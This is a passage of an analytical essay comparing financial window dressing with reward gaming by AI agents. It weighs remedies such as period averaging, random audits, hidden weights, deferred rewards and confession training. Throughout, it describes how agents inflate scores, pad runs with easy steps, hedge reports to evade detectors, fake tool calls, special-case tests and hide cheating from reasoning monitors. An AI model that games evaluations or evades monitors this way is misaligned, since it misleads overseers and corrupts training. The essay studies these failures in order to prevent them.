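Here $M_t$ is the day's market return, $S_t$ is how much small companies outperformed large ones that day, $V_t$ is how much cheap "value" stocks outperformed growth stocks, and $W_t$ is how much recent winners outperformed losers. A negative $\beta_M$ means that the disclosed portfolio was less exposed to the market than the one the fund had held, and a positive $\beta_W$ means that it contained more winners. The two coefficients therefore measure the two kinds of dressing separately. Chowdary and Banerjee estimate that 21.3% of disclosures hid market risk and 7.5% were dressed with winners.

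An agent could close the gap between its overall grade and its step average in the same way. In the invented example, the overall grade at training step 800 was 8.0 and the step average was 6.0. Suppose a run with these grades has ten steps, and the agent adds ten easy ones, such as tidying files, that each earn 10 marks. The step average rises to (60 + 100) / 20 = 8.0. If the overall grade stays the same, the gap disappears, although the agent has done none of the difficult work it had neglected. Developers should therefore separately measure the accuracy of the report, the quality of the required parts and the amount of padding.

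An agent can also evade FaithDetector by writing a report so vague that it contains nothing to check. Yang and colleagues suggest testing evaluators with three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. A good measure of honesty should score the accurate report above the other two.

Training an agent against an imperfect detector may teach it to evade the detector. A detector is likely to stay useful for longer if developers use it only to monitor training and keep its results out of the reward. Even then, if they keep discarding the versions of an agent that it flags, they may unintentionally select for versions that evade it.

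All these tests depend on a trustworthy log. The agents that faked tool calls in their transcripts could have made a false report match a false log. The software that runs the agent should therefore write the log and store it where the agent can't change it.

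## Which evaluation and incentive designs reduce the problem?

Detection finds gaming only after it has happened. To prevent it, developers can change what the score rewards so that an agent can't raise it by polishing one moment. Regulators and employers have tried several such changes, usually with side effects.

### Averaging over the period

In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed basing most of the figures in banks' systemic-importance scores on averages over the whole year, to stop banks from lowering their scores by shrinking briefly at year end.

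How much this helps depends on how many dates go into the average. The bank in the earlier example has a score of 335 and needs one below 330 to qualify for the lower capital requirement. Suppose it can cut its score to 325 for a day at a time.

| What regulators measure | Days on which the bank must shrink |
|---|---|
| Year-end value | 1 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 3 |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 7 |
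| Average of all 365 days | 183 |

Banks and regulators are now arguing about how often to measure. In 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed using averages for some figures it measures on a single date each year. In SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, trade groups for banks and securities firms ask for monthly averages for derivatives and averages of quarter-end figures for cross-border claims. They argue that daily figures would overstate derivatives, which build up until banks periodically cancel offsetting contracts. That may be fair for derivatives, but averaging quarter-end figures would leave banks with only four dates a year to prepare for.

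The Basel Committee (2025) used year-end data again in its 2025 assessment and had not settled its own consultation on the international change by June 2026.

Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, estimate that the current rules cause about half of the year-end fall in privately negotiated derivatives, a reduction of 3% to 5% of global activity each year. Averaging would presumably not affect the other half, which has other causes. The largest US banks dispute the evidence through their lobby group, the Financial Services Forum, whose *GSIB scores and window dressing* finds no clear case for systematic window dressing by those banks between 2018 and 2023. The group has an interest in that conclusion, and its data don't cover banks outside the US.

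Averaging could also reduce the services that banks offer during the rest of the year. *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* suggests that averaging may calm the repo market at year end but cut banks' capacity to hold assets. A bank that can no longer lower its capital requirement by shrinking for a few days must either hold more capital or stay smaller for longer, and regulators may have intended this.

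Averaging an AI agent's step grades can hide a harmful step. If nine steps earn 8 marks each and the tenth earns 0 because the agent deleted the user's database, the average is still 7.2. Developers who average step grades therefore need a separate rule for serious harm.

### Inspecting at random

When measuring the whole period takes too much work, an evaluator can check a few parts without revealing in advance which ones. Suppose an agent reviews twenty contracts, and being careless on a contract saves the agent effort worth 1 mark. After the work is done, the evaluator picks one contract at random and checks it.

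If the evaluator checks one of twenty contracts at random and deducts 30 marks for a careless review, the expected loss from carelessness is 30/20 = 1.5 marks per contract, and the agent does best to review all twenty carefully. If the penalty is only 10 marks, the expected loss is 0.5 marks, and the agent does best to be careless throughout. The evaluator would then do better to announce which contract it will check, because the agent would at least review that one carefully. Edward Lazear made this argument in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006).

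In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken tested the effect of audits on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Villages normally faced a 4% chance of a government audit. In villages told beforehand that an audit was certain, missing spending fell by about eight percentage points. But project officials' relatives became more likely to get jobs on the roads, so some of the favouritism shifted to a form that auditors were less likely to punish.

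Olken compared audits that were certain to happen with audits that were unlikely, so his study is evidence for checking more often but not for choosing at random. Brazil has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Avis, Ferraz and Finan estimate that a past audit reduced later corruption in these municipalities by 8%, mainly because it made officials expect legal consequences.

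Developers could similarly grade randomly chosen segments of each run. If they grade one random step of the password-reset job, the patchy run (2, 9, 3, 3, 8) scores 5.0 on average and the steady run 6.0, so training favours steady work. A single comparison wrongly favours the patchy run 40% of the time, when the draw lands on the 9 or the 8. Averaging many draws reduces this error, because the patchy run's marks have a standard deviation of 2.9 and the average of 100 draws has a standard error of 0.29.

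A grader who sees random segments of an agent's work needs enough context to understand them. Developers should also test the finished product, because a program can fail even if every segment of the work looked sound. They already train robots on ratings of short clips from all parts of a task, but for agents that write reports after hours of work, the argument for grading random segments is based mainly on theory and an analogy with audits.

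### Hiding the weights

An evaluator who measures everything can still conceal how much each part will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates who couldn't predict an exam's questions would have to study the whole syllabus. They also describe how law schools responded when *U.S. News* published the weights in its rankings, including 25% for selectivity and 20% for graduates' employment. Some schools cut full-time places to raise their median test scores and created make-work jobs for their own graduates.

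In Ederer and colleagues' model, a worker knows which of two tasks is easier, but the employer doesn't and needs both done. If pay depends on a weighted sum of the results and the worker knows the weights, the employer can't get both types of worker to do both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. The employer can instead announce two formulas, each favouring a different task, and use one at random without telling the worker which.

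A simple example shows how choosing at random which task counts can lead a worker to spread effort across tasks. A worker has 10 hours and earns 1.1 marks an hour on the first task and 1 on the second. If both tasks count equally, the worker does best to spend all 10 hours on the first. If a coin toss after the work decides which task counts, a worker who cares only about the average mark still spends all 10 hours on the first, and gets either 11 marks or nothing. A cautious worker would split the time to reduce the risk. For example, a worker who values marks by their square root does best with 5.24 hours on the first task and 4.76 on the second, which earns 5.8 or 4.8 marks depending on the toss.

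The benefit of concealment depends on this caution. Ederer and colleagues prove that some open scheme is better when the worker isn't cautious enough, when the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, or when balanced work matters little. Concealment is better than every open scheme when, for example, the worker has only a slight preference between the tasks. But concealment adds risk, which workers dislike, so the employer has to pay them more.

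Standard reinforcement learning raises the average reward, so an agent trained this way resembles the worker who spends all 10 hours on the first task. Random weights produced even effort in the ten-step model only because each extra unit of effort on a step earned less than the one before. Developers could make the agent more cautious by rewarding the square root of the marks. They could also skip the coin toss and reward only whichever task earned fewer marks. The agent would then do best by spending 4.76 hours on the first task and 5.24 on the second, which earns 5.24 marks on each. Ederer and colleagues avoid complicated pay formulas partly because employees find them hard to understand, but that reason doesn't apply to training an agent.

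Keeping a fixed set of scoring weights secret would do little to prevent gaming, because training reinforces whatever scores well even if the agent never sees the formula. Developers would have to draw new weights at random for every run.

### Paying the same rate throughout

A pass mark or a bonus can make one moment worth gaming even when the evaluator weights every step properly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987) considers a worker who can see the results so far and adjust their effort. If the worker gets a bonus for reaching a target, they can relax when well ahead and may give up when far behind. With linear pay, each extra unit of output earns the same amount whatever has happened before.

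Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that linear pay is the best possible scheme if the worker's attitude to risk doesn't depend on wealth and working conditions stay the same. More elaborate schemes can look almost perfect in theory, but Ederer and colleagues explain that they may perform badly if the employer's assumptions are slightly wrong.

Linear pay would have removed the software salesperson's reason to offer a discount. At a flat 10% commission, a $1 million deal earns the salesperson $100,000 whether it closes this quarter or next. Discounting it by 20% to close it early reduces the commission to $80,000.

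The Federal Reserve also wants to make its capital requirement less sensitive to small differences in a bank's score. If the extra capital rose smoothly, by 0.05 percentage points for every ten points of score, the bank with $500 billion of risk-adjusted assets would need $250 million less capital after moving from 335 to 325, instead of $2.5 billion less. But a similar bank moving from 380 to 370, which currently gets no reduction, would also need $250 million less. A smooth rule would therefore greatly reduce the incentive for banks just above a threshold to lower their scores, while creating a small incentive for other banks to do so.

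Linear pay also works only if the later period counts toward the reward. A salesperson who is about to leave still gains by closing deals early, and an agent that won't be graded on the next session still gains by leaving problems for that session. Linear pay does not correct a judge who gives the closing report too much weight, either.

Coding agents often get a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. With twenty tests, an agent that fails only the last one can gain the whole reward by writing a special case for it. If the reward were the share of tests passed, the special case would add only 0.05. But an agent could then get 0.95 by solving the nineteen easy tests and ignoring the hard one, and its program would be of little use to someone who needs all of it to work.

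### Delayed pay and delayed checks

Deferred pay reaches employees later, and a clawback recovers pay already received. Both are meant to make employees bear the cost when a result they inflated later reverses. In Stein's model, managers who sell 10% of their stock at today's price will give up $1.83 of next year's profit for the last dollar they add to this year's. If a rule halves that share to 5%, they will give up only $1.45 for the last dollar.

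An agent whose pay is delayed can still game the evaluation by trying to look good when the delay ends. In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that companies' spending on research and equipment grew more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's stock became available to sell.

Clawbacks can also push managers towards other ways of managing earnings. American stock exchanges now require listed companies to recover certain executive pay if they have to correct their accounts. Cutting research never requires such a correction, even if it harms the company. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) covers companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily. Their managers relied less on accounting choices and more on changes to operations,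 and total earnings management did not fall.

For an agent, developers can hold back part of the reward until they know whether the work lasted. Suppose leaving a mess raises the mark at delivery by 1 and lowers a later check by 2. If the later check makes up a share $d$ of the reward, leaving the mess changes the reward by

$$(1-d) - 2d = 1 - 3d$$

The mess stops paying once the later check counts for more than a third.

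Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *RLHS*, using chatbots that advised shoppers. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings could earn approval with advice that left shoppers worse off. Chatbots served shoppers' goals better when they were trained on ratings from people who had first seen the simulated outcome of the purchase. This is good evidence for grading with hindsight, although giving advice is much simpler than two hours of programming.

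Real software may take weeks to fail, and by then other people may have changed it. An agent held responsible for every later defect might also avoid useful but risky repairs. Developers can avoid some of the wait by having a second agent try to extend the code immediately and grading the first agent partly on the result.

### More frequent reports

More frequent reports leave companies less time to hide a problem, but they also give managers more deadlines. In *Financial Reporting Frequency, Information Asymmetry, and the Cost of Equity* (2012), Fu, Kraft and Zhang found that American companies that reported more often between 1951 and 1973 had lower financing costs and a smaller information gap between investors. But in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), which covers much the same period, Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam found that companies cut investment substantially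 after they began to report more often.

British evidence is more reassuring. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) found no significant effect on investment when Britain made quarterly reports compulsory in 2007 or when it dropped the requirement in 2014. Fewer than 10% of companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports by the end of 2015. British companies could describe their quarter in words instead of publishing full accounts, which may have put less pressure on managers.

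The United States may soon provide another test. On 5 May, the SEC (2026) proposed letting listed companies report half-yearly instead of quarterly. The proposal was still pending in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that a group of professors thinks the proposal overstates the benefits of the change and understates the harms.

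Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that the CFA Institute and two organisations for financial advisers expect the SEC's proposed retreat from quarterly reporting to widen information gaps and raise costs. Keep It Quarterly, a campaign group, counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). These figures measure opposition to the proposal rather than its likely effects.

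If the SEC adopts the rule, companies will choose to be "quarterly filers" or "semiannual filers", as *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) calls them. Some might choose semiannual reports to shield long research projects from short-term pressure, and others to delay bad news. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore not show the effect of reporting frequency.

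Developers could also review an agent's work more often, but each review would become another moment to prepare for. An agent graded every ten minutes might avoid restructuring a program because the tests would fail for half an hour, even if the program badly needed it. This prediction rests only on the analogy with companies.

### Showing the evaluator the whole period

Sometimes an evaluator already wants to weight a period evenly and only needs help doing so. Healy and Lenz (2014) asked participants to judge the economy from graphs of each year of an unnamed president's term, and showed only some of them the total growth. Those who saw the total stopped overweighting the election year. *Study looks for reason, solutions for voters' short-term view of economic returns* (Maclay, 2014) reports that Healy and Lenz also tested whether voters forget earlier years or think the final year is more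 informative, but concluded that the main cause of the overweighting was the missing total.

The choice of units can also affect the bias. Some participants saw yearly incomes, such as $32,400, $33,100 and $33,800. Others saw the same information as growth rates, which in this example fall from 3% to 2.1% even though incomes are rising. According to sciencehabit's summary, *How Voter Shortsightedness Skews Elections*, people judged accurately when they saw incomes, but the bias returned when they saw growth rates.

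Lenz found a similar pattern outside the experiments, in a 2012 poll described in YouGov's *Why recent economy matters*. People used a four-point scale to rate the economy over President Obama's whole term, in each of his first three years, and "these days". A one-point better rating for "these days" went with a 0.44-point better rating for the whole term, compared with 0.15 points for the same improvement in the 2011 rating. Lenz warns that some people may have taken "these days" to cover much of the term, and that their overall view may have shaped their view of the present.

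*More misinformed than myopic* (2014) reports evidence against the view that voters are short-sighted. In a survey before the 2012 election, voters judged recent economic changes no more accurately than longer-term ones, and the time period had no consistent effect on whether they held the government responsible. People could still give too much weight to a recent period that they also misremember. In that case, the figure they are given has to be accurate as well as complete.

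Software could calculate a summary from the agent's log and put it above the agent's report, such as "17 of 20 contracts read in full, 3 never opened". The agent should not write this summary itself, because it could then game the summary too. For a coding agent, the experiment with units suggests showing the total number of tests that now pass, not the number fixed since the agent's last message. Developers should also measure how these changes affect reviewers, because the evidence so far comes from voters.

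### Step grades during training

Developers can also grade each step separately and use the grades as rewards. *Math-Shepherd* (2024) did this for mathematics problems without human graders. A model completed the problem several times from each step of a solution, and the step's grade depended on how often the completions reached the right answer. Training on these grades raised a small model's accuracy on a set of school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%.

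DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 reported that the company had stopped using a learned model to grade each reasoning step, partly because it led to reward hacking. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame the usual practice of adding up the grades, which encourages a model to produce whatever kind of step scores highly. Training collapsed early when they used the sum. When they instead valued each point in a solution by the lowest grade still to come, the model learned about as well as it did from checking final answers, with 30% as many training steps.

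Using the lowest grade as the reward also makes it harder to make up for neglected work with a brilliant ending. For the patchy run, the lowest grade is 2, and improving the report from 8 to 10 doesn't change it. But one unfairly harsh grade can determine the whole reward, and an agent gains little from doing the other steps well.

Separate grades can still reward an agent for setting up a later success. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe an agent that writes the tests for a program and then the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write easy tests, because they made the next step more likely to earn a reward. The researchers prevented this by grading each step on how useful an overseer expected it to be, without passing any later reward back to it. An agent trained this way would gain nothing from holding back a finished feature for the closing demonstration.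 But it might fail to learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

### Grading the log first and rewarding admissions

A judge could mark the log and the finished product before opening the closing report. The report could then change the mark only for its accuracy, coverage and clarity, so a confident tone could not shape how the judge reads everything else. Judges would still see the commentary, and they miss more good work without it. The reading order needs to be tested by having half the judges read the report first and half read it last. Until then, the proposal rests on the experiments with voters and on how judges respond when commentary changes.

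Penalising an agent for what a monitor finds in its log can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a coding model when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. With enough training, the model still cheated but stopped revealing the intention. Actions are harder to disguise than reasoning, so grades should depend on actions wherever possible.

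Developers can also reward an agent for admitting what it left undone. Suppose complete work earns 10 marks, an admitted gap earns 6, and a hidden gap earns 10 if nobody notices and 0 if the judge catches it. With a probability $p$ of being caught, honesty pays if

$$10(1-p) < 6$$

The judge must therefore catch more than 40% of hidden gaps. If an admitted gap earned 9 marks, catching 10% would be enough, but finishing the work would add only one mark, so an agent might stop early and admit it. Admitted gaps should also earn marks only if the judge can confirm them in the log, since an agent could otherwise make them up.

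In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI tried to reward honesty separately from the answer. After answering, a version of GPT-5 wrote a separate account of any rules it had broken. A judge rewarded the account only for honesty, and an admission did not lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. But a model can't confess an error it hasn't noticed, and honest confessions don't guarantee honest closing reports, so users would need to see the confession too.

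### Where the comparison with finance fails

A policy in training can attempt the same task millions of times, while a fund manager faces only four quarter-ends a year. This repetition makes random grading more useful, because errors that differ from run to run tend to cancel out. It also makes a consistent bias more dangerous. If a grader always gives an extra half mark for a neat final page, training can find that bias, even though an employee might never notice it in a boss.

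A policy has no career or retirement savings to protect and needs no extra pay for taking risks, so developers can set penalties that no employee would accept. But deferred pay influences people because they look forward to the money, while a reward changes a policy only when the training procedure uses it. If developers reward a run and find a defect months later, withdrawing the reward doesn't undo its effect. The policy keeps the rewarded behavior until they train it again with the corrected score.

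Threats of later punishment might still influence a model whose behaviour depends on what it believes about its graders, as o3's did. That would be a different mechanism from deferred reward, and developers would have to test it separately.

Developers can log every step of a run, so evaluation during training is limited by attention rather than access. They can also return to the moment before an agent skipped its tests, make it run them, and measure how much the finished program improves. Repeating this over many runs would give an estimate of the step's true weight $v_t$. Financial regulators can't rerun a company's year to get such an estimate, and much of financial regulation tries to make up for the fact that outsiders see a company's accounts only a few times a year.

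The comparison with investors is closer once a customer is using the agent. Like an investor reading a quarterly statement, the customer may have only the closing report to go on and no time to read the log.
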